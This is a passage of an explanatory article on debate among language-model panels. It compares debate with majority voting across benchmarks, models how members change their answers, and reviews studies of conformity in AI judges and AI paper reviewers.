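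A simpler explanation for part of debate's lead is that the scoring program could not read some of the first answers. Choi and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. With the earlier paper's method of extracting answers, debate beat the vote by 75.3 to 67.0 percent. When they told members to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0 to 88.7 percent. *Who Convinced Whom?* also reports that unreadable answers were most common in the first round, which puts a vote taken then at a disadvantage. GPT-3.5 may have formatted its answers more consistently than Qwen, so this doesn't refute the original result, but the format alone shifted the gap between debate and the vote by more than debate's lead on GSM8K.

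### Five members, seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues then ran the comparison at greater length. Their panels had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, both far weaker than the models of late 2026. The seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, GSM8K, the medical and formal-logic parts of MMLU, two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), and HH-RLHF, where a model picks the more helpful or harmless of two texts. These are the average accuracies:

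| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Fully connected debate, 2 revisions | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Fully connected debate, 5 revisions | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 revisions | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse debate, 5 revisions | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Centralised debate, 2 revisions | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralised debate, 5 revisions | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

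The vote had the highest average score with both models, even though it used only five responses per question, compared with fifteen for a debate with two revisions. Longer debates usually scored lower. Centralised debate scored below a single answer, perhaps because one member's mistake then reaches the whole panel.

With Qwen, the vote leads only because of the 100 arithmetic questions, on which it scored 99 percent and the fully connected debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored almost the same, with 73.2 percent for the vote and 73.4 for the debate. The debate scored lower on GSM8K but one to three points higher on medicine, formal logic, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF. With Llama, the vote leads the best debate by about two points even without the arithmetic questions.

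The same paper repeats the comparison in four other settings. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debate result were nearly equal, at 94.3 and 94.0 percent on GSM8K and 86.7 percent each on HellaSwag. With three copies of GPT-4, voting and debate scored within about a point of each other on four benchmarks after one or two revisions. After a third revision, debate was 1.3 and 1.5 points behind on two of them.

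When the five members had different roles, the better method depended on the test. On GSM8K, a panel including a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7 percent by voting and 89.0 percent in the best debate. On the medical questions, a panel including a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2 percent by debating and 82.4 percent by voting, a difference of only five questions out of 272.

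The last check used summaries of news articles, which a program cannot count as votes. Choi and colleagues scored the best member's summary in each round by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary. The score rose only slightly, from 0.276 for the best single summary to 0.283 after three rounds. The check covered only 30 articles, and overlap in wording does not measure whether a summary is true, so the result is weak evidence about debate on long answers.

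### Beliefs as counts

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues built a model of how members change their minds. For a question with K possible answers, a member's belief is a list of K positive numbers, which behave like counts of votes already seen. Let α be the count for the right answer and S the sum of all the counts. To respond, the member draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way of turning counts into uncertain probabilities, and then draws an answer using them. Averaged over both draws, the chance of a right answer is

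$$p = \frac{\alpha}{S}$$

To revise, the member adds one to the matching count for every answer it reads. If it reads n answers and c of them are right, its new chance of being right is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\alpha + c}{S + n}$$

Now suppose the members it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. The expected number of right answers among the n is then np. Since α = Sp, the expected new belief is

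$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p$$

For example, suppose five members each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that p = 0.6. If four of the five answer correctly, each member's p rises to (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7. If only two do, it falls to 0.5. On average three answer correctly, so the expected p stays at 0.6.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Individual debates can move towards the right answer or away from it, but in this model these movements cancel out over many debates.

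The condition about equally reliable neighbours holds when identical members all read one another. It can fail in a ring, because two members may read different answers and form different beliefs. Choi and colleagues give a counterexample with four members, but in their tests of sparse debates on formal logic, average accuracy stayed within about two points from one round to the next. If members differ in skill but all read one another and hold beliefs of equal total weight, the group's overall belief is a martingale.

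They conclude that voting "does essentially all the work". Their theoretical support for voting is an inequality showing that a large enough panel almost always picks the right answer if its members are more likely to choose that answer than any other. For a panel of five, the inequality is uninformative unless the margin is very wide. With two options, each member must be right more than about 82 percent of the time. Condorcet's exact sum is a better guide for small panels.

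### What the theorem takes for granted

In this model, members count answers and ignore reasons, so a careful proof and a wild guess carry equal weight. Debate is supposed to help because members can tell a good argument from a bad one. The model leaves out that ability, so the theorem's conclusion is partly built into its assumptions. The theorem does show that exchanging answers among equals isn't enough for debate to help. This fits the original experiment, in which debate lost most of its advantage when members saw no reasoning.

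Two later papers add a signal that can favour the right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the member's private critique of what it has read. If the critique favours the right answer, belief in that answer rises on average from round to round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by its author's confidence, which produces a similar rise if more confident answers are more likely to be right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

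Only measurement can show whether real models recognise better arguments often enough to matter. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the five members and describe it as essentially flat across rounds, but their series starts after the first revision and so leaves out the largest change. On arithmetic, single Qwen answers were right 81.4 percent of the time, but the members averaged 54.0 percent after one revision. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1 to 77.4 percent. It changed by less than two points on the other five benchmarks. Llama's members also lost 8 to 10 points on the two mathematical benchmarks, but gained 4 on CommonsenseQA and 6 on HH-RLHF.

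If accuracy followed a martingale, it should not fall 27 points in one step over a hundred questions. After two revisions, only 49 percent of Qwen's arithmetic answers were right, yet a vote over them was right on 76 percent of the questions. The wrong answers must therefore have been scattered, so members do not seem to have talked each other into a common mistake. One possible cause of the drop is unfinished or unreadable responses, since members had to fit each response into 512 tokens. Whatever the cause, the martingale theory does not explain the result on arithmetic, the benchmark that contributes most to the vote's lead over debate with Qwen.

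### How the vote can get worse while its members do not

The theorem concerns the accuracy of an average member, not of the final vote. Debate can make the vote less accurate without making any member less accurate.

If five independent members each answer a two-option question correctly 60 percent of the time, their majority is correct 68.3 percent of the time. If they first debate until they all agree, and the debate has no tendency towards the truth, each member is still correct 60 percent of the time. The majority is then also correct 60 percent of the time, because the members no longer err independently and so can't outvote each other's mistakes.

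The counting model shows the early part of this decline. With starting counts of 3 and 2, a vote is right 66.7 percent of the time after one revision and about 65 percent after unlimited revisions. Accuracy doesn't fall to 60 percent because members in this model still choose their answers at random according to their beliefs, even when they all hold the same beliefs.

On hard questions the effect reverses. If five independent members are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 31.7 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if they converge. Benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so a debate in which no member learns anything can still slightly raise or lower the score.

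Debate improves on a vote only if it corrects wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that these two effects largely cancel, so debate is only slightly better than voting on average. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, agents rarely reversed a wrong consensus, but such reversals had the strongest link with final accuracy. Agents that started in a correct majority almost never left it.

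### Holding on to right answers

If models lose about as many right answers as they gain during debate, protecting the right ones should help. Choi and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with Qwen.

Their "oracle" version freezes a member's answer as soon as it is correct. Average accuracy rose to 82.9 percent after five fully connected revisions and to 83.6 percent in the sparse design, compared with 76.9 percent for the plain vote. A real system could not do this, because it would have to know the right answer. The oracle result also overstates the benefit of debate, because every round gives members another chance to guess right, and the oracle keeps lucky guesses along with reasoned corrections.

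The other two versions use the majority answer in place of the correct one. In the "conformist" version, a member keeps its answer if it matches the majority answer from the previous round. In the "follower" version, each member has a 30 percent chance of adopting that majority answer and otherwise revises as usual. Both versions beat ordinary debate in every design tested. After five fully connected revisions, for example, the follower version scored 75.8 percent on average, compared with about 71 percent for ordinary debate.

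Neither version matched the plain vote in any design. Their best average was 76.3 percent, and much of the improvement came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where ordinary debate had done the most harm. The rules seem to work by keeping the panel close to its first vote, which the program could have returned without any debate. They also make a majority equally hard to overturn whether it is right or wrong.

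### Voting or agreeing

The debates described so far all ended in a vote, but a panel can also talk until enough members agree on one answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of ending a debate among three copies of Llama 3, each playing a different expert.

Under the three consensus rules, members speak in turn, and each says whether it agrees with the previous message. The discussion ends when more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree, depending on the rule. Under the four voting rules, members discuss the question for three rounds and then vote on the proposed solutions. Depending on the rule, they cast one vote each, rank the solutions, divide points among them, or approve as many as they like. Approval voting mostly failed because members tended to approve everything, and 59 percent of the approval-voting debates on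 MMLU ended without a decision.

The paper's headline is that voting improves reasoning tasks by 13.2 percent and consensus improves knowledge tasks by 2.8 percent. Both figures are differences in percentage points between the average voting rule and the average consensus rule, leaving out approval voting, for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Neither compares debate with a vote on independent answers. The results for each dataset, and for the 70-billion-parameter version, look less tidy:

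| Dataset | Voting minus consensus, 8B | Voting minus consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | +13.1 | +13.5 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | +26.4 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | −2.3 | +1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | −4.9 | −2.6 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | −1.3 | −0.6 |

Two thirds of voting's 13.2-point advantage on reasoning comes from the murder mysteries, because the smaller model failed to follow the prompt there under the consensus rules. With the larger model, the gap on the murder mysteries disappears. Voting's advantage on reasoning, averaged in the same way, falls to 4.4 points, nearly all from SQuAD, and the advantage of consensus on knowledge is 0.7 points. Within SQuAD, voting did better only on questions that the passage answers, and consensus did better on the rest. Most of the larger model's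 debates failed to beat a single member reasoning step by step.

Kaesberg and colleagues meant to vary only the decision rule, but the rule also changed how long the panels discussed. Voting panels averaged 3.4 rounds and consensus panels 1.4. The extra rounds may have lowered the voting panels' accuracy. In a separate test on StrategyQA, the accuracy of three-member panels tended to fall as discussion went on, except for a jump at the tenth round. Adding members, up to ten, raised accuracy slightly.

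Their more useful finding is that requiring each member to draft its own solution before the debate raised StrategyQA accuracy by 3.3 points on average. In the default set-up, one member proposes a solution and the others respond to it, and they often just polished that first proposal. A stricter version of the requirement also bans conversation, so that members see only the solutions from the previous round. It raised accuracy by 7.4 points on average over the voting rules. Du and colleagues had used a similar procedure from the start.

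The two changes also made the members' final answers more varied. Prompting members to be critical made the answers about as varied as the stricter version did, but gained only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help less when it comes from telling members to disagree than when it comes from having them work separately.

### A broader benchmark

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested three forms of debate on nine models and 13 datasets, six of which include images, with about 500 questions from each. One form follows the original procedure, with three members and two rounds. In the adversarial form, one member defends an answer and another has to oppose it. In the third, each member follows a different method of reasoning. The rival was a majority vote over five samples. On the seven text datasets the averages were:

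| Model | Single answer | Vote of five | Original debate | Adversarial debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.0% | 52.6% | 53.9% | 38.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3% | 61.5% | 61.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 60.1% |

The original debate beat the vote with four of the five models, and its average lead over all five was 0.6 points. Adversarial debate did worse than a single answer every time, and the loss was largest with the weakest models. A model told to oppose must attack right answers as well as wrong ones.

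Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with knowledge, but they compare debate with single answers. When debate is compared with voting, the pattern is nearly the opposite. Averaged over the five models, debate beat the vote by 2.3 points on the medical exam questions of MedQA and by 2.1 on MMLU-Pro, but trailed it by 0.3 on the competition mathematics of MATH. Debate raised Qwen2.5-14B's MATH score from 79.8 to 84.2 percent, but voting alone reached 82.8. Debate also lost to the vote on two mathematical benchmarks in *Debate or Vote*, which fits this pattern. A likely reason is that wrong calculations seldom agree with one another, so correct answers tend to win the vote and debate has little to add. GPQA does not fit the pattern, since the vote beat debate there with all five models, by 2.2 points on average.

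On the image datasets, debate scored 2 to 5 points higher than the vote on average. The vote was a weak baseline there because it used step-by-step answers, and reasoning step by step sharply lowered accuracy on some of these tasks. On questions about pathology images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.4 percent when it answered directly, 26.0 when it reasoned first, 27.0 with the vote and 42.6 with debate.

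Mixing models did not help much either. In the original form of debate, panels drawn from several models averaged 72.9 percent on three text datasets, the same as the best panel made up of copies of one model. Mixing may still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the worst panel of copies averaged 63.6 percent.

### Where failed debates go wrong

Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by cause. They attributed 65 to "collective delusion", in which members reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up during the debate but the final selection missed it. In the remaining 18, either a member with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus, or the debate broke down into repetition or garbled formats.

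If these proportions hold elsewhere, a perfect final selection would correct about one in six failed debates. But sorting the failures this way does not show that debate caused the rest. If all three members began with the same wrong assumption, a plain vote would have failed too. A sample of failures also leaves out every question that the members answered correctly through debate after a bad start.

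*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) comes closer to isolating the harm done by debate. It compares debate among ten copies of one model with the same copies revising their own answers alone, on school maths problems with large numbers. For all three models tested, the questions that only solitary revision got right outnumbered those that only debate got right, by 5.9 to 1 for Ministral, 1.6 to 1 for Qwen and 1.3 to 1 for Llama. Ministral got 100 questions right through solitary revision but wrong through debate. After the first round of debate, at least one copy had the right answer on 96 of them, and a majority had it on 56. A majority vote at that point would have got those 56 right, but the group went wrong in later rounds.

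*Who Convinced Whom?*, which also used solitary revision as a control, found that debate made members more likely to be right or wrong together. This held even on questions where they had disagreed at first, so question difficulty cannot fully explain it. Debate therefore lowers a panel's number of effective votes, and three members who agree after a debate provide less evidence for their answer than three who agreed before reading each other's work.

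## Models that change their answer to match the group

Models that come to agree during a debate may have changed their answers because they read a better argument, or because most of the panel disagreed with them. Conformity means moving towards the group's answer because the group holds it, regardless of the merits of the arguments.

The idea comes from experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as another line, after several actors posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the actors' answer about a third of the time, but people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

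### Four causes of a changed answer

Language models are harder to test for conformity because they often change an answer even without seeing anyone else's. Sampling may produce a different answer the second time, or a request to reconsider may act as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Experimenters therefore have to measure how often a model changes its answer when simply asked again.

Seeing the other models' answers, even without reasons, can lead a model to change its own. It may be treating an answer's popularity as evidence that it is right (social proof), or it may adopt the group's answer however unreliable the group is. Reading the others' reasons can change further answers, whether or not the reasons are sound. In some cases, a reason may point out a real mistake, which the model recognises and corrects.

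Experimenters can show the model nothing new, the group's verdicts alone, or the verdicts with reasons. It is harder to isolate cases where the model was rightly persuaded, because a model that changes from a wrong answer to the right one may only have followed a majority that happened to be right.

### Seven judges and 600 pieces of code

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code correctly solved programming problems. The judges, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, went through one blind round and three rounds of debate. Seven other models had written the 600 pieces, and Shu checked each one against a full set of tests.

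In the blind round, the judges saw only the problem and the code. In the debate rounds, each judge also saw the other six judges' previous verdicts, in random order and without names, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each verdict. Shu dropped a piece of code as soon as any judge returned an unreadable verdict, which left 291 pieces with a full set of verdicts in every round.

| Round | Unanimous | One-vote splits | Verdicts changed | Majority right |
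|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| Debate 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Debate 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Debate 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all of the convergence happened in the first debate round, while accuracy rose by less than a point. On the 323 pieces with readable verdicts in the first two rounds, 96.3 percent of verdict changes went towards the majority the judge had seen, excluding six changes that followed a tie.

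Most of these changes were probably corrections. In the blind round, the judges split on 176 of the 291 pieces, and the majority was right on 160 of those, so a judge that joined the majority usually gave up a wrong verdict. The average judge therefore became more accurate, while the majority vote barely improved.

The debate also made the panel's errors unanimous. The blind majority was wrong on 24 pieces, and at least one judge disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22 pieces, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. In one case, a judge that had found a real bug dropped its objection and wrote: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

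The lost dissent was a weak warning of error, because the judges had split on two thirds of the errors but also on 60 percent of all the code. A close vote was a better warning. Across all 600 pieces, the blind majority was right on 65.3 percent of those decided by one vote and 85.5 percent of the rest.

A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems showed the same pattern. One round of debate raised the share of problems with unanimous answers from 73.8 to 97.2 percent, and the number of unanimous wrong answers rose from one to seven.

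### When one ballot can change the result

Suppose a designer wants to replace one judge's vote with the result of an actual test. The replacement changes the count by at most one, so in a panel of seven it can only change the outcome of a 4–3 vote. The expected change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = P(\text{4–3})\,\bigl[P(\text{fix} \mid \text{4–3}) - P(\text{break} \mid \text{4–3})\bigr]$$

where "fix" means that the new ballot corrects a wrong majority and "break" means that it overturns a right one. Without any 4–3 votes, even a perfect ballot is useless.

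Shu replaced one judge's vote at a time with a ballot that reported whether the code passed a fixed fifth of its tests. Doing this for each of the seven judges on 291 pieces of code gave 2,037 substitutions per round. In the blind round, eight substitutions changed the outcome, all from wrong to right. They came from only two pieces of code, each with a wrong 4–3 majority, where replacing any of the four wrong votes corrected the outcome. In the debate rounds, no substitution changed the outcome.

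Two pieces of code are too few to show how much such a vote would help, but the arithmetic applies to any panel. Anyone adding a test as one vote should do so before the judges read each other's verdicts. Overruling the majority outright is possible even when the vote isn't close, but it requires some way of guessing which majorities are wrong.

### How much the other judges contributed

Shu then repeated the first debate round under three other conditions, starting from the same blind verdicts. In the first, the judges carefully reviewed the code again with no information about the other judges. In the second, they saw the others' real verdicts without the reasons. In the third, they saw invented verdicts, chosen at random regardless of the code and justified with stock phrases. For 280 pieces of code, the verdicts were readable in every condition.

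| What the judges saw | Unanimous | Share of the full rise |
|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts, stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Nothing new, asked again | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

Four fifths of the rise in unanimity happened without any contact between the judges. Seeing the real verdicts added 6.1 points, and seeing the reasons added another 4.3 (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Shu notes that even this last increase may not be due to persuasion, because the prompts with reasons were also longer. But cutting each explanation off at 400 characters may have weakened some good arguments.

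These controls make the 96.3 percent figure weaker evidence of conformity. With only two possible verdicts, a dissenter who changes for any reason joins the majority. Asking again without peers produced 83.6 percent unanimity, so most changes in that condition must also have been towards the majority.

The random verdicts are a weaker test than they seem. In this condition, 89.5 percent of the changes went towards the invented majority, and Shu concludes that the judges followed the random majority in either direction. But each invented verdict had an 82 percent chance of being "correct", so a majority among six of them is "correct" about 99 percent of the time. If the judges simply tended to switch to "correct" on a second look, the result would be much the same. A version with equal numbers of "correct" and "incorrect" majorities would distinguish between the two explanations.

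The unanimity figures are better evidence that verdicts influence the judges. Random verdicts led to less agreement than no verdicts, and real verdicts led to more.

In the first debate round, the share of verdicts that judges changed ranged from 0.7 percent for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1 percent for Doubao-Seed-1.6. The judges ranked in almost the same order when they were shown random verdicts. The differences may reflect how stable each judge's verdicts are rather than how easily others influence it, since asking again without peers changed about as many verdicts overall.

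### The code that dropped out

More than half the pieces of code dropped out of the comparison, including 277 in the first debate round. Those 277 differed from the pieces that remained. In the blind round, 31.1 percent of them had been one-vote splits, compared with 3.7 percent of the remaining pieces, and the majority had been right on 70.8 percent of them, compared with 92.0 percent of the rest.

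Comparing all the blind verdicts with only the surviving ones would exaggerate the rise in unanimity by about 13 points, making it appear to go from 25.0 to 93.8 percent. Shu avoids this by following the same pieces of code throughout, but the results then mostly describe easy ones.

One judge, Doubao, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses. When Shu recalculated the results without it, unanimity still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 percent in one round. That calculation covers only 298 pieces of code, though, so most of the contested code is still missing.

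### Changes for better and for worse

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran a similar comparison and recorded whether each change helped. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The comparison used 1,040 of the 1,048 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 answers to test. Each copy then answered again in three separate conditions. The copies changed 37.0 percent of their answers when they reconsidered on their own, 46.9 percent when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6 percent when they also saw the others' reasoning.

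How often a model changes its answer depends partly on the wording of the request. On a set of expert science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider. The rate also varies widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, reconsidering alone changed 11.9 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74.1 percent of Qwen3-Plus's.

Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" if a copy of the model kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing how the others answered. Of the 3,277 answers that copies kept when reconsidering alone, 960 (29.3 percent) changed in this way.

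The rate of strict conformity is probably too high, because an answer that survives one retry isn't necessarily stable. Another 581 answers changed in the retry but not after the copy saw the others' answers, so some of the changes counted as conformity must also be due to chance. Seeing the others' answers raised the share of changed answers by only 10 percentage points, while strict conformity accounts for 18 percent of all the answers tested.

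| When the answer changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after seeing reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In the last row, slightly more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Persuasion toward the right answer should be easiest to see in this row, because these answers had not changed in either of the other conditions.

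Among the wrong answers that remained after reconsideration, 49.2 percent came from copies that had no right answer among the other four, and only 11.3 percent came from copies that faced a right majority. Hao and colleagues therefore compared wrong copies that could see a right answer with copies that were right to begin with, adjusting for how many others shared each copy's answer. When copies saw only the others' answers, the wrong ones switched to the right answer 33.1 percent of the time, and the right ones switched to a wrong answer 24.4 percent of the time. When they also saw the reasoning, the figures were 40.4 and 32.1 percent. Seeing the reasoning increased both kinds of change by about the same amount, so it did not help the copies tell good answers from bad ones.

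The number of peers supporting an answer mattered much more. In one test, GPT-4o was given constructed answers from four peers. It answered correctly 14.0 percent of the time when one peer was right, 61.2 percent when two were, and 89.2 percent when three were. The result at two against two suggests some preference for the truth, but the model usually followed a three-to-one majority, whether that majority was right or wrong. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that in ordinary debates, models were most likely to give up a right answer when no other member shared it. The size of this effect varied considerably between models and datasets.

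Hao and colleagues tested the effect of bad reasons by giving models a single peer's wrong answer and varying the text that came with it. They drew the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates at which models adopted the wrong answer are much higher than in an ordinary debate.

| Text accompanying the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
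|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when a plausible argument came with it. Compared with a bare claim, generic text in place of an argument made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer but DeepSeek less likely. DeepSeek seems to have treated the empty explanation as evidence against the answer.

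Majority votes were equally accurate after a full debate and after reconsidering alone, at 77.35 percent over all 4,900 questions. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 majorities and made another 107 wrong, while using 57 percent more tokens. On the disputed questions, the average copy was right 45.9 percent of the time after a full debate and 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone.

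Hao and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by predicting which answers were most likely to change and telling the copies that gave them to stay independent. Among the targeted answers, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. A similar instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in a high-risk group of answers, but the experimenters had used the answer key to limit that test to copies that were already right.

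### Dissent that members keep to themselves

A group member may repeat the majority's answer in public but give a different one in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of when this prevents a correct minority from persuading the group.

In each round, a member that disagrees with the majority it can see states the majority's answer with probability c and otherwise states its own. A member that states the majority's answer also adopts it privately with probability a. Visible disagreement makes members reconsider at a rate set by ρ, and a member that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r. The net rate of correction is γ = ρ(2r − 1), because some members that had the right answer also reconsider and switch to a wrong one.

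Now suppose almost everyone is wrong and only a small share Z of the members privately hold the right answer. After one round, this share becomes

$$Z_{t+1} = \bigl[\,1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma\,\bigr]\,Z_t$$

The group loses ca of its right members because they repeat the wrong answer and then adopt it. It gains (1 − c)γ from the disagreement that members do voice. The minority grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires

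$$c < c^{*} = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

One of the paper's simulations uses a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which gives a γ of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. If reconsidering leads to the right answer only half the time, γ and the threshold are both zero, and a small minority with the right answer can never grow. This is close to the counting model of Choi and colleagues, in which exchanging answers does not tend to favour the truth.

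Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on puzzles in which each group member holds different clues and the group must pool them to find the answer. In every round, each member publicly recommended an answer and could share one clue. The researchers also prompted each member separately for its answer, telling it that nobody else would see the reply.

Members sided with the majority more often when told to value cohesion than when told to answer honestly. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the further c rose above the threshold. Language models that reason before answering voiced dissent more often, but their c stayed above the threshold under every instruction because they tended to adopt the majority's answer privately as well. With reasoning switched off, they were less likely to adopt it privately, and discussion helped more.

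Here, "withheld" covers more than hidden dissent. A member counts as withholding if its previous private answer differed from the majority's and it now states the majority's. This includes members that have just been persuaded or would have changed their answer anyway. There is no condition in which members simply answer again, so the measured rates of *a* and *c* combine all four causes of a changed answer.

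A follow-up experiment that set c directly in four models supports a narrower conclusion. Discussion lost nearly all its benefit when members always had to state the majority's answer. Making them always state their own answer increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private. Hidden dissent therefore seems to be a problem in some models, and asking members to be honest can't help once they have adopted the group's answer.

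### Opinions that hardly move

Models can argue a great deal about questions of opinion without changing their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 survey questions on politics and society, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Panels of two or three members consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, three different GPT-5.6 models, or models from three companies.

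Each member chose an answer, and then the members took turns replying to one another's messages. For each turn, Qian gave the replying member a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to challenge every position, or no instruction on tone. The member also reported how much it agreed with the message and which answer it now chose.

Across the panels, members reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of friendly replies and 10 to 19 percent of hostile ones. Another model, which saw neither these reports nor the instructions, judged that the replies' text mostly matched the reported agreement. Yet 92.2 to 96.6 percent of final choices were the same as the initial ones.

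Qian also secretly told some members to oppose the message they were answering. The other member then reported mild disagreement in 76.0 percent of its replies, up from 25.7 percent in the ordinary debates, and changed its choice 7.7 percent of the time, up from 6.4 percent.

The contrast with the earlier experiments comes partly from how each study counts changed answers. Hao and colleagues report changes only on questions where the copies disagreed, which were about a fifth of the total. Answers to unanimous questions stayed the same, so a full debate left about 89 percent of all original answers unchanged. In Shu's first debate round, the judges kept 88 percent of their verdicts. Qian's figure of 92 to 97 percent also includes cases where the members agreed from the start.

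The tasks also differ. A claim that a program fails on an empty list can be checked, but a reasonable argument about education may not make the opposite view wrong. Qian suggests that members given the same prompt and with similar knowledge rarely offer each other new information. In one of the exceptions, a member changed its answer after its partner explained how people ordinarily read the survey question.

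Members also had less opportunity to follow a group. Even without instructions on tone, they strongly agreed with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they received, and a panel of two has no majority. They could also see what they had written earlier. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of choosing the same option again rose from 45.9 percent before it had stated an answer to 93.0 percent afterwards.

Qian's result shows that the amount of disagreement in a transcript poorly predicts how many group members will change their answers, but not that current models resist a majority.

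### Eight reviewers of conference papers

Reviewing a scientific paper falls between these tasks, since some faults can be checked and others are a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, 2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the models with the human record at four stages: independent reviews, the reply to the paper's authors, discussion among reviewers, and the final decision.

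A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did, but adding models helped much less than adding people. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors. Even with their reviews pooled, the models missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

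When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to a summary of the study in Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues report that the models moved together through the later stages while their shared errors persisted. The researchers tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

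The last stage used nine models as decision-makers. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8 percent when they read the human reviews. Some of this gap is expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those human reviews.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, and people converge as language models do. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), a study of decisions at a large machine-learning conference, cites figures showing that reviewers there left 81 percent of their scores unchanged after the first round in 2024 and 75 percent in 2025. It also cites an experiment in which reviewers of medical grants agreed more with their own panel after discussion, while different panels agreed less with one another. Convergence within a panel of people or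 models does not show that the panel is getting closer to the truth.

### When following the majority makes sense

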